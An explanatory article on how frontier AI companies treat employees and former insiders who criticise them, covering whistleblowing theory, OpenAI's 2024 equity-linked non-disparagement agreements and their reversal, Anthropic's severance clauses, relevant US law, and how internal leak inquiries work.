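# How frontier AI companies treat employees and former insiders who criticise them in public

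## Why insiders speak out, and why companies resist

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They need secrecy because rivals and foreign states would like to have their designs, and cohesion because large teams can't build quickly if they distrust one another. But much of what the public learns about the risks of these models comes from employees, who are expected to protect both. In June 2024, thirteen current and former workers with ties to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Right to Warn open letter. They wrote that as long as governments exercise no effective oversight, insiders at these companies are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* also quoted their complaint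 that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, executives fear that a company becomes unmanageable once staff can release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

### Dissent, criticism, whistleblowing and leaks

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or director with first-hand knowledge of the company. Insiders who object can do quite different things, and much of the dispute over any case is about which of them the insider did.

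Suppose an engineer at a hypothetical lab learns that her employer released a model before a planned biosecurity test had finished. If she writes to her manager and the head of safety that the release was a mistake, that is internal dissent, which is disagreement that stays inside the company. If she posts under her own name that her employer releases models too fast, relying only on what the company has published, that is public criticism. If she takes the test log to a regulator, that is whistleblowing, which is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it. A leak is the disclosure of confidential information without authorisation, whatever the motive. A colleague who sends a reporter the design of the next model because he enjoys the attention is leaking but not whistleblowing.

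Whistleblowing and leaking overlap. If the engineer sends the test log to a reporter, it is a leak, because she has disclosed confidential information without permission. It is also whistleblowing if she suspects that the log shows a danger and publication would reach people who can act on it. The company that calls her a leaker and the friends who call her a whistleblower may both be right. A resentful engineer can still have a genuine test log, so it settles little to argue, as Transformer noted companies sometimes do, that a source is merely a disgruntled employee.

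### Exit, voice and silence

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman argued that people who think an organisation is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or object and try to change it, which he called voice. People can leave without giving reasons, but management then learns only that something is wrong. Objecting can show management what is wrong, but it takes time and effort and leaves the speaker exposed.

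Exit and voice affect each other. An objection carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. But where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses the members who would have complained best. For Hirschman, loyalty is the attachment that keeps these people in the organisation long enough to complain, so loyal members are often troublesome rather than quiet.

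Hirschman also noticed that people can leave an organisation and still be affected by it. Unlike a customer who switches brands of soap, parents who move their child out of a bad public school still have to live among the people it educates. In such cases, he argued, the real choice is between voice from inside and voice from outside. A researcher who believes her employer is building something dangerous to everyone is in a similar position. If she resigns, she loses her salary but is just as exposed to the danger, so it is not surprising if she keeps talking about the company.

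Often, though, a person with a concern neither leaves nor objects. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, used that term for when employees widely withhold information about potential problems. They wanted to know why a whole workforce stays silent about something everyone can see. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the argument, they traced the answer to managers, who fear negative feedback and find it less accurate and more threatening when it comes from below. Many managers also hold unstated beliefs that employees look after themselves, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Managers with these beliefs ask for little feedback, attribute objections to self-interest and show irritation at people who bring bad news. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. They feel shut out and become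 less committed, which confirms what their managers believed about them.

Employees who compare notes can draw the wrong conclusion. In an example from Morrison and Milliken, somebody dissents and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues infer a punishment, the story spreads, and before long everybody believes that the company punishes dissenters, whatever the reason for the missed promotion. The result is a chilling effect, in which people who have not been punished stay silent because they fear they could be. A company can cause this by retaliating once, but it seems that it can also happen without any retaliation, and the two cases look the same to colleagues.

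The evidence for this account is suggestive rather than strong. The 2000 paper presents a model but does not test it. The shorter version cites a survey of 845 line managers by the magazine *Industry Week*, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), 85% of the employees interviewed had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. But the study interviewed only 40 people, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, and that is too few to show how common silence is in general. The reasons people gave are more useful. The belief that speaking would make no difference was the third most common, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's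 joint research on employee silence* (2015), so fear is only part of the explanation. Milliken and colleagues thought silence may make sense for an employee who expects her manager to react badly and then make her job harder, and they did not treat it as a failure of character.

### The immune-system comparison

Management researchers have described resistance within companies as a "corporate immune system". Gerhard Schmidt of Hewlett-Packard first suggested the idea, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Subsidiary Initiatives to Develop New Markets*. *Fighting the corporate immune system* (Birkinshaw and Ridderstråle, 1999) examined 44 initiatives, both successful and failed, that managers of Canadian subsidiaries had tried to get past their parent corporations, and used "immune system" to mean the forces that resisted these initiatives. All 44 were business proposals, and none was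 about whistleblowing.

People in a company can resist a colleague who turns out to be right, as happened at the American company NCR. By 1980 its factory in Dundee, Scotland, had shrunk from 6,500 employees to 770 and was close to closure. The new general manager, Jim Adamson, began to develop cash machines there, although that job belonged to headquarters in Dayton, Ohio. The development group in Dayton actively resisted him. He cooperated with Dayton as far as he could and continued to sponsor his own research privately. By 1986 Dundee had 35% of worldwide cash machine shipments, ahead of IBM and Diebold. The people in Dayton were wrong but not necessarily malicious, since they were defending an arrangement that gave them the work.

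The immune-system comparison explains well how resistance can arise without anyone ordering it, and why it can fall on good ideas as readily as on bad ones. Schweizer and Lagerström (2020), in *"Wag the Dog" initiatives and the corporate immune system*, followed the Indian subsidiary of Volvo Bus as it tried to introduce a value product that did not fit the parent's way of thinking. They argued that such initiatives provoke resistance whatever their potential. This is a single case, but it would explain why critics of AI companies often report that nobody seemed to weigh what they said. The most successful of the outward-looking initiatives that Birkinshaw and Ridderstråle studied won allies outside the corporation early, and confronted headquarters only when they were well established. A critic inside a frontier lab would find that approach hard to follow, because the company may discipline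 her for talking to outside allies.

Comparing a company's resistance to an immune response misleads in other ways. When a lawyer drafts a contract term or a manager decides whom to dismiss, a person has made a decision and can answer for it. Calling the result an immune response excuses it as a reflex. The comparison also encourages us to take sides before anyone has examined the criticism, because it casts the critic as either an infection or healthy tissue under attack. Gilley, Godek and Gilley (2009), in *Change, resistance, and the organizational immune system*, observed that an immune system is generally a good thing, though it can misjudge a threat or attack the body it is supposed to defend. Some criticism is wrong, and a lab that reversed every decision to which some employee objected would be no safer and would probably release nothing, including safety fixes. Whether the resistance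 was healthy depends on whether the critic was right, which the comparison doesn't help us determine.

### When a person speaks

The fear and the futility that Morrison and Milliken described fit into a simple rule. A person speaks when

V × Δp > r × L

Here V is the value to that person of the change she seeks, and Δp is the probability of that change if she speaks out minus its probability if she doesn't. The probability of retaliation, as she perceives it, is r, where retaliation means harming someone because they raised a concern. L is what she would lose if retaliation occurred, in the same unit as V.

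In an example with invented numbers, the engineer wants a rule that no model is released before its tests are finished, and she would give up $1,000,000 over her career to see the company adopt it. She thinks the chance of adoption is 10% if she stays quiet and 25% if she speaks, so Δp is 0.15 and the left side is $150,000. She puts the chance of retaliation, r, at 20%, and retaliation would cost her $600,000 in pay and shares. The right side is therefore $120,000, and she speaks. If a colleague who complained last month then misses a promotion, and the engineer raises her estimate of r to 30%, the right side becomes $180,000 and she keeps quiet, although the untested model is just as dangerous as before. If retaliation would have cost her $2,000,000 from the start, a perceived 8% chance of it would have been enough to silence her.

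An insider can also be less likely to speak out when a colleague might do it instead. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague will raise the same objection with the same effect, and that a second objection would add nothing. Her Δp falls by half, the left side drops to $75,000, and she waits for the colleague, who may well be waiting for her. A joint letter is one way to avoid this, and thirteen signatories are harder to ignore or punish than one.

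The right side of the inequality doesn't depend on whether the critic is correct, so a company that raises r or L discourages sound warnings along with foolish ones. The people who still speak out are then those with unusually strong conviction or little to lose, and managers may conclude from them that critics are zealots. It is easier to raise Δp inside the company by acting on good objections, so that nobody needs to take them elsewhere.

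The rule has limits. Some people regard speaking as a duty and never weigh the costs and benefits. Giving them an enormous V makes the rule fit, but then it no longer explains anything. Outsiders also know little about the size of the terms. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders, reviewed six cases of named whistleblowers at AI and large technology companies and found that some company-level change followed in all six. This may overstate Δp, because AIWI chose the six, together with sixteen anonymous cases, from more than seventy, relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate anything. Disclosures that led nowhere are also less likely to become known. The losses varied widely. Three of the six went on to found organisations, and one still works for the company concerned. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two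 legal cases and about £10,000, and remains unemployed.

### What is unusual about frontier labs

Everything so far would apply to a bank or a car maker, but frontier labs differ from most employers, starting with how they pay. Google and Meta are listed companies, but researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have held much of their wealth in shares that don't trade on any exchange. Such shares are hard to sell except in a tender offer, an organised sale to approved buyers, so the company keeps some control over the money after the employee has earned it. Most of OpenAI's staff also work at will, meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and Transformer pointed out that they could then lose lucrative future payouts. L can therefore be very large. Daniel Kokotajlo put about $2 million at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which AIWI says was 85% of his family's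 net worth. Anthropic may lose some of this control over its employees' shares, as it has filed for a public listing with a valuation target of $2 trillion, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information*. Once shares trade publicly, former employees can usually sell them without the company's help, though often only after a waiting period.

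Critics also have few other employers to turn to, because only a handful of companies have the computing power to train frontier models. A researcher who becomes known for falling out with one of them has perhaps four or five others to try. But she also has some power, because the labs compete for a small pool of people. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argued that objections from staff work partly because many people at these companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies are afraid that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys" and that hiring will suffer. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was making the case for more such pressure, so he was judging its record as an advocate. Still, the mechanism he describes is the one Hirschman identified, in which voice is backed by a believable threat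 of exit. It will work better for a sought-after researcher than for a contractor who labels data.

The labs' secrets are also unusual. An idea about how to design or train a model can be worth a great deal of money and still be short enough to pass on in a short conversation. A bigger problem for anyone trying to write a fair policy is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety warning. If a new design makes a model faster but its reasoning harder for humans to inspect, both competitors and outside safety researchers would want to know about it.

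Frontier labs have also published their missions. Anthropic presents itself as a lab that puts safety first, and its founders cited concerns about governance when they left OpenAI, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. A published mission attracts people who believe in it, for whom V is high, and gives them a standard to hold the company to. A critic at a frontier lab can often quote the company's own promise, whereas one at an ordinary software firm has to argue that the firm ought to care about the danger.

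Finally, insiders may object to conduct that is legal. In April 2025 anonymous insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut the safety evaluation of its flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI lists the episode among its sixteen anonymous cases. If the account is accurate, the company may have fallen short of what people expected without breaking any law, and people who report lawful but dangerous practices often have weaker protection than those who report fraud. The harms are also uncertain and mostly in the future. Some could arise from models that a company uses internally long before any release, where outsiders cannot see them. Even a sincere and well-informed warning can be mistaken, and there may be no way to find out early.

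### The companies' case

The labs have models and trade secrets to protect. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a Saudi national on suspicion of bugging meetings at OpenAI. The allegation is unproven, but a company facing that possibility has to look into unexplained contacts with outsiders, and most of them will turn out to be innocent. Many of those who worry about AI want the labs to be stricter about security, since nobody supervises a stolen model. A leaked training method also saves a competitor the work of developing it, and the commercial damage is the same whether the employee shared it in good faith or sold it.

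Companies' most interesting argument against leaks is that they discourage candour, which directly affects safety. People speak bluntly about risk and share half-formed ideas when they expect the discussion to stay private. If someone passes it to a reporter, fewer people will be invited to the next meeting, and those left out may include the one who would have spotted a flaw. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over their handling of sensitive information. The company said that its work requires "a high degree of trust" and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, while the three warned that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from speaking openly about risks, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Both fears are reasonable and compatible, because managers and staff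 stop confiding in each other when managers have experienced a leak and staff have seen a dismissal.

All these arguments are about confidential information, so they give a company no reason to silence a former employee who criticises it using only public information. Such criticism reveals no secrets and damages no one's trust. Yet until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements prohibited even this kind of criticism.

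## Exit contracts that bought silence with earned shares

A non-disparagement clause in a contract forbids someone to criticise a company, even with true or public information. Companies often include one in a severance agreement and pay for it, for example with a few extra weeks of salary. An employee who refuses to sign loses only that extra money. Until May 2024, OpenAI offered departing employees nothing new in return for signing. It told them they had to sign to keep their vested equity, meaning the shares or share-like units they had already earned.

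### What a leaver had to sign

Kelsey Piper revealed the arrangement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published by the news outlet Vox on 17 May 2024. Five days later, Vox published a longer account based on hundreds of pages of leaked company documents. Together, the two articles show how the process worked.

OpenAI's power over the units came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that manages them. Under these documents, a former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days lost her vested units. A general release is a promise not to bring legal claims against the employer, and employers commonly ask for one. A new recruit who read her paperwork very carefully might have worked out that she would one day have to sign a release, but she could hardly have guessed what else would be in it.

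When she resigned, OpenAI sent her the agreement and a separation letter that repeated the 60-day condition. The agreement required her to give up her legal claims, not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of her life, and not to reveal that the agreement existed. She could lose every vested unit if she refused to sign or later broke these terms.

A departing OpenAI employee might also have much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another employee, who had asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing could affect their equity and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". But Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested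 equity was "egregious and unusual".

The agreement was also odd as a contract, because each side normally has to give something of value, which lawyers call consideration, and OpenAI offered only equity that the employee had already earned. OpenAI could have argued that the equity had always depended on signing a release. A court might not have accepted this, especially for a lifelong ban on criticism that nobody had mentioned when the employee joined. But a departing employee with a week to decide and perhaps millions of dollars at stake was in no position to test the question in court.

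Much of the agreement's effect came from its secrecy term. People who had signed could not mention the agreement, so current staff could not learn about it from former colleagues, and outsiders could easily mistake silence for contentment. OpenAI says that it never cancelled anyone's vested units, and nothing in Vox's reports contradicts this. The threat could still have worked, because people stay quiet when they expect retaliation, and if nobody speaks out, the company has no reason to cancel any units.

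### Exclusion from share sales

After one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units, according to Vox. In later letters, it instead warned him that if he did not sign he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

For a holder who needed the money, being shut out of OpenAI's tender offers could be nearly as bad as having their equity cancelled. OpenAI had no stock market listing, so they were left with a valuable asset and practically no one to sell it to.

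Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has units worth $2,000,000 at the price in the next tender offer. The company cancels none of them but excludes her from the offer, so she must wait five years for a stock market listing to sell them at the same price. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $2,000,000 in five years is worth 2,000,000 ÷ 1.1⁵, or about $1,240,000, today, so exclusion costs her about $760,000. If there is also a 30% chance that the company fails before it lists, the expected value drops to about $870,000 and her loss rises to about $1,130,000.

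OpenAI's valuation rose from over $80 billion in mid-2024 to a reported $500 billion or so in October 2025, so a holder who had to wait to sell would probably have come out ahead on paper. But nobody could be sure of that in 2024, and holders couldn't use unsold shares to pay a mortgage or a lawyer in the meantime.

OpenAI could also restrict sales without excluding anyone outright. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described the rules from internal documents. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity, compared with $10 million for current employees, and they typically sold months later. People who had joined a competitor could not take part in the official tender and sold in separate transactions that the company arranged. To take part in a sale, former employees had to comply with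 all applicable company policies "as determined by OpenAI". Another term allowed the company to buy back a former employee's units at fair market value whenever it chose. This alarmed people who had reported a fair market value of $0 to the tax authorities each time they received units. They had asked OpenAI whether they could lose their stock for nothing, although the value declared when units are granted need not be their value years later.

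OpenAI said it separated current from former employees to avoid delaying the sale for people still at the company. It said it kept competitors' employees apart because it was legally required to share certain information with everyone in the same tender, which in the past had included unannounced terms of its dealings with Microsoft. That is a reasonable concern about competitors' employees, but it does not explain why former employees who had not joined a competitor could sell only a fifth as much as current employees. OpenAI also told CNBC that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the chance to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. If so, it had not carried out the threat in its letter. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, thought the company was playing hardball but was far from alone, since private companies usually keep wide discretion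 over resales.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and the reversal of May 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he expected that this could mean losing his equity. Refusing left him free to criticise the company but not to reveal its secrets, because he still had to keep the confidentiality promises he had made on joining.

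Accounts differ over whether Kokotajlo lost his equity. Piper wrote in her first article that he had to surrender the money. Time wrote that not signing "would have cost him approximately $2 million", and AIWI wrote that he risked that sum. AIWI's wording seems right, because OpenAI later told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. If it kept this promise, Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he could not have known that he would when he refused to sign.

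OpenAI changed its position within a week of Piper's article. After publication, it first said that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources saw this as a change of policy, and when she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May the chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised for it and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

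The documents that Vox published on 22 May made these statements harder to accept. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. They contained the 60-day rule and the power to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero and to decide who could sell. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the exit agreement. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

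It is hard to believe that nobody in charge at OpenAI understood the policy. The terms governed how the company paid its own staff, several senior executives had signed them, and as recently as that spring the company had been pressing people to sign within a week. Altman's claim could still be true, since chief executives sign many documents and may not read them all. Even if he did not understand the policy, he was responsible for it, as he acknowledged.

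In a 23 May memo seen by CNBC, OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel vested units or enforce non-disparagement terms. The company also said it would remove such terms from its standard departure paperwork.

The memo did not mention tender offers. One former employee wrote to the company in late May to ask under what circumstances it would exclude people from sales, and had received no answer by the time CNBC reported on the matter in June. Another, who had just resigned, posted in a company-wide Slack channel that his trust in the leadership was "completely broken". He asked how Altman could expect people to trust him with artificial general intelligence when Altman had failed at the more basic task of not threatening departing employees.

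OpenAI dealt with most of the remaining complaints later in June. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), it gave current and former employees the same sales limit, let people who had joined competitors take part in the official tenders, and promised not to enforce the forced buy-back. It kept one preference for current staff, who would come first if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. It did not say whether former employees could take part in the rounds in which staff donate equity to charity.

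### How many people did OpenAI release?

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. In 2026, AIWI cited a count of over 500 former employees bound by the agreements, of whom only five had publicly confirmed their release. Both reports can be accurate, because OpenAI could have released people who never confirmed it publicly, so the low count doesn't show that the company broke its promise.

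Bloomberg described the former employees OpenAI said it was releasing, whereas the count covers those who had announced their release. The count dates from the weeks just after the release, so although AIWI repeated it in 2026, it doesn't cover the two years since. The 500 were former employees who might have signed, not known signatories.

Most people who leave a company don't want to attack it or be named in a news story about it, so they have little reason to announce a release. The secrecy term was another obstacle. Someone whom OpenAI had freed to criticise it might still have been bound not to mention the agreement, so she couldn't safely explain why she hadn't criticised the company before. But anyone who hadn't received the release message could have told a reporter anonymously, so OpenAI would have struggled to hide a large-scale breach of its promise to release people. The most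 likely explanation is that OpenAI released most signatories and few of them said so.

OpenAI's release did not cover people whose non-disparagement provision was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. Mutual clauses are more defensible than the standard one because each side gives something up. But they are more likely to cover senior people who could negotiate, and who may have the most to tell.

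### The complaint to the SEC, and what the law forbids

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates American investment markets. Their lawyers followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, dated 1 July 2024. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) first reported the letter. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who took concerns to federal regulators. According to Legal Dive, they objected that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for going to regulators. OpenAI told the Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement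 terms from its departure process.

SEC Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011, prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Legal Dive pointed out that a company can break the rule without punishing anybody, because a clause that discourages people from contacting regulators is enough. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources $225,000 over separation agreements that barred employees from collecting whistleblower awards, and the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over confidentiality terms with no exception for SEC whistleblowers. If OpenAI's agreements were as the complaint described them, its record of never cancelling equity would therefore be no defence. The complaint's description remains an allegation, and the letter was not a finding that OpenAI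 broke the rule.

Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office gave the letter to reporters, said that OpenAI's practices appeared to cast "a chilling effect" on whistleblowers, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought the company's permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed. The number of requests matters because a rule that employees must ask first could deter them from asking at all, which would stop disclosures without the company refusing any. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also raised the lifelong ban on criticism with Altman.

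Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, which is narrower than the publicity suggested. An employee could use it to report a lab that misled its investors about safety testing, but it would probably not help her if the lab told investors the truth and released a dangerous model anyway. It gives her no right to talk to a newspaper in either case.

American labour law protects some of what a departing employee might say to colleagues or the press about her working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb*, a case about a Michigan hospital, the National Labor Relations Board held in February 2023 that an employer breaks the law merely by offering employees a severance agreement with broad non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. The board reasoned that the offer itself pressed employees to give up their right to act together over conditions at work. A federal appeals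 court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 without endorsing the board's wider reasoning, and in February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had interpreted the decision broadly. Neither step overturned the decision, but it has never covered supervisors or managers, and a warning about what a model might do to the public is not obviously about working conditions.

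California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, goes somewhat further. Since 2022 its law has not let separation agreements stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and it has required employers to allow at least five business days to consult a lawyer. Seven calendar days normally contain five business days, so OpenAI's deadline may have met the minimum, even if it was hard to find a lawyer and get useful advice in that time. California also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, which is why lawyers CNBC consulted had doubts about the old tender rules for people who joined rivals. Some were also thinking of a federal ban on such agreements that was due to begin in September 2024, but a court in Texas set it aside that August.

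All these protections depend on the kind of information or who receives it. None gives a former employee a general right to say that her old company is reckless. This leaves a gap in protection for people who speak out about conduct that is dangerous but legal. The sponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, hope to narrow it.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, but said it had never tied them to vested equity. In mid-2024, after criticism on an internet forum, the company acknowledged that it had included them by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It said that their routine use conflicted with its mission and that it had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June.

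Some of these clauses were secret, as OpenAI's were. Neel Nanda, a researcher now at Google DeepMind, left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. He confirmed that he received a cash payment for a secret non-disparagement clause in his separation agreement. He had no equity that the company could threaten to take, and he described nothing improper about the deal, but in hindsight he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. Anthropic released him from both the clause and its secrecy when he asked.

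Anthropic first suggested that some of its non-disparagement agreements were unclear about whether people could mention them. Critics replied that the ones they knew of explicitly forbade it, and pressed the company to say so. In *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that the company was not denying it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and that everyone was now free to say they had signed one. He added that Anthropic would still honour its existing obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

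By the same test, Anthropic does better than the other company on the central point. It bought silence with money that the employee would not otherwise have received, so she could refuse and be no worse off. But its record on secrecy is poor. Someone reading Nanda's public remarks about AI companies before 2024 could not have known that he had promised not to disparage one of them. Nor could readers have known this about anyone else who signed such a clause and went on to evaluate or regulate the labs.

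Clauses that pay departing employees not to criticise the company have some justification. A company that has parted badly with an employee may be unable to answer their public accusations without revealing private facts about them, and a paid agreement can suit both sides. This argument is stronger for a dispute about a bonus than for one about the safety of a model, because silence about safety withholds information from people who had no part in the agreement.

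### The contracts in 2025 and 2026

The exit terms that labs now ask departing employees to sign are only partly public. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both committed to removing non-disparagement terms from their standard agreements, but both kept their mutual ones. Neither commitment rules out a clause negotiated with a particular person. Much less is known about the exit terms of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The absence of a scandal at these companies is not evidence that their contracts are generous, since OpenAI also went years without one.

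The evidence about equity is better. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's tender offer that December ran under the looser rules. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026), published by Augment, a firm with a commercial interest in private share sales, puts the next one, in October 2025, at about $6.6 billion. More than 600 current and former employees reportedly took part, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each. This suggests that former employees could sell, but it doesn't show whether any of the participants had criticised the company.

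The labs have also shortened the time before equity vests. OpenAI cut the wait for new employees from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the wait entirely, and xAI made a similar change, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI said it wanted to encourage new employees to take risks, but the change also lets a recruit who is troubled by what she finds leave early without forfeiting everything. Losing unvested equity is a normal consequence of resigning. Jacob Coxon lost his when he left Anthropic two months before his first shares were due, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This differs from losing shares already earned, because the company takes nothing back.

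Former employees with no non-disparagement clause must still keep the company's secrets, unless the law protects a particular disclosure. The 2024 reforms therefore did more to let them voice opinions than to let them share the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether those opinions are right.

### What happens when employers lose the power to silence

Research on ordinary employers gives some idea of how much criticism such agreements suppress. The economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers anonymously. California, Illinois and New Jersey had passed laws that stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct such as harassment. The economists compared reviews before and after these changes with reviews from elsewhere. Reviews became more negative once the laws were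 in place, which suggests that workers had been keeping bad experiences to themselves even when they could post anonymously.

The design is much better than asking people whether a contract silenced them, but the result applies only loosely to AI labs. The laws followed a wave of public attention to sexual harassment, which may have encouraged people to speak regardless of their contracts. People who write reviews are not a random sample of employees, and a more negative review is not necessarily more accurate. The laws also covered unlawful conduct in companies of every kind, whereas the typical warning from a frontier lab insider is about a lawful decision and a harm that has not happened yet.

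OpenAI's reversal provides very weak evidence about whether the clauses kept people silent. Twelve days after the release message, current and former employees published the Right to Warn letter, which several former OpenAI researchers signed by name. The timing is consistent with the release having made people more willing to speak. But Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had never made the promise that the others were released from, and publicity about the clauses may have prompted people to sign as much as their removal did.

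## Leak investigations and contact with outside safety researchers

OpenAI stopped holding former employees to their non-disparagement terms in 2024 but, like every lab, kept the right to protect its secrets. An employee can therefore keep her job after calling her employer reckless, then lose it later over how she handled a document. The company runs the leak inquiry and decides what happened to the document, even though it is also the injured party.

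### How an inquiry works

A leak inquiry usually starts with a news story containing details that only insiders should know, or an alert that somebody has copied an unusual number of files. Investigators then list the people who had access, using document permissions, meeting invitations and membership of chat channels. They interview people on the list, search work accounts and laptops, and may ask to look at personal phones. Once they make a finding, managers choose a sanction, which can range from a reminder of the rules to dismissal or a call to the police.

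An inquiry at Google worked much as it should, finding files, uploads and dates that a court could test. Linwei Ding, an engineer, copied company files into a notes app, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024). A Chinese firm was reportedly paying him $14,800 a month. Google noticed in December 2023, and one of its investigators interviewed him. He promptly resigned and bought a one-way ticket to Beijing. Google gave the case to the FBI, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

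Most leak inquiries never reach a court. An employer that can dismiss people at will doesn't have to prove anything, and the evidence is often much weaker than a folder of stolen files. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people knew about a new design and exactly one of them described it to a reporter. At the start, each has a 1% chance of being the source. Investigators then learn that one of them exchanges disappearing messages with an outside researcher. If the real source had an 80% chance of doing this and an innocent colleague a 20% chance, the probability that she is the source is

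(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 3.9%

The discovery has almost quadrupled the suspicion against her, and she is still 96% likely to be innocent.

The company might dismiss her anyway. If keeping a source would cost it $100 million in further leaks, and dismissing an innocent researcher would cost it $2 million, then the expected cost is about $3.9 million for keeping her and only about $1.9 million for dismissing her. But her colleagues can't tell why she went, and they may stop reporting problems. If their silence costs another $3 million whether or not she was the source, dismissal costs about $4.9 million, and the company would do better to keep her and look for stronger evidence. That cost is harder to see than a leak published in a newspaper, because the company can't count the warnings its employees withhold.

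### When safety work looks like a leak

Investigators trying to identify a leaker will look for contact with outsiders, encrypted messages and a strong interest in the leaked subject. A researcher whose job is to help outside evaluators may show all of these signs during normal work.

A researcher who has permission for the contact may still not be safe. Suppose her lab lets her discuss its test procedures with an outside evaluator. The evaluator asks why the model's reasoning has become harder to follow, and an honest answer would involve the unreleased design. She replies in general terms, on an app that the evaluator uses but the company has not approved. Her manager approved the conversation, but perhaps not the app or that particular answer. If the manager gave permission only in a casual remark, nobody can establish afterwards what it covered.

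Disappearing messages make leak investigations harder for both sides because they erase the record that could show whether someone leaked. They are still a sensible precaution for people who discuss valuable secrets, since they protect a conversation if someone later steals or hacks a phone. Companies have ordinary reasons to forbid them for work, including the duty to preserve evidence when someone sues.

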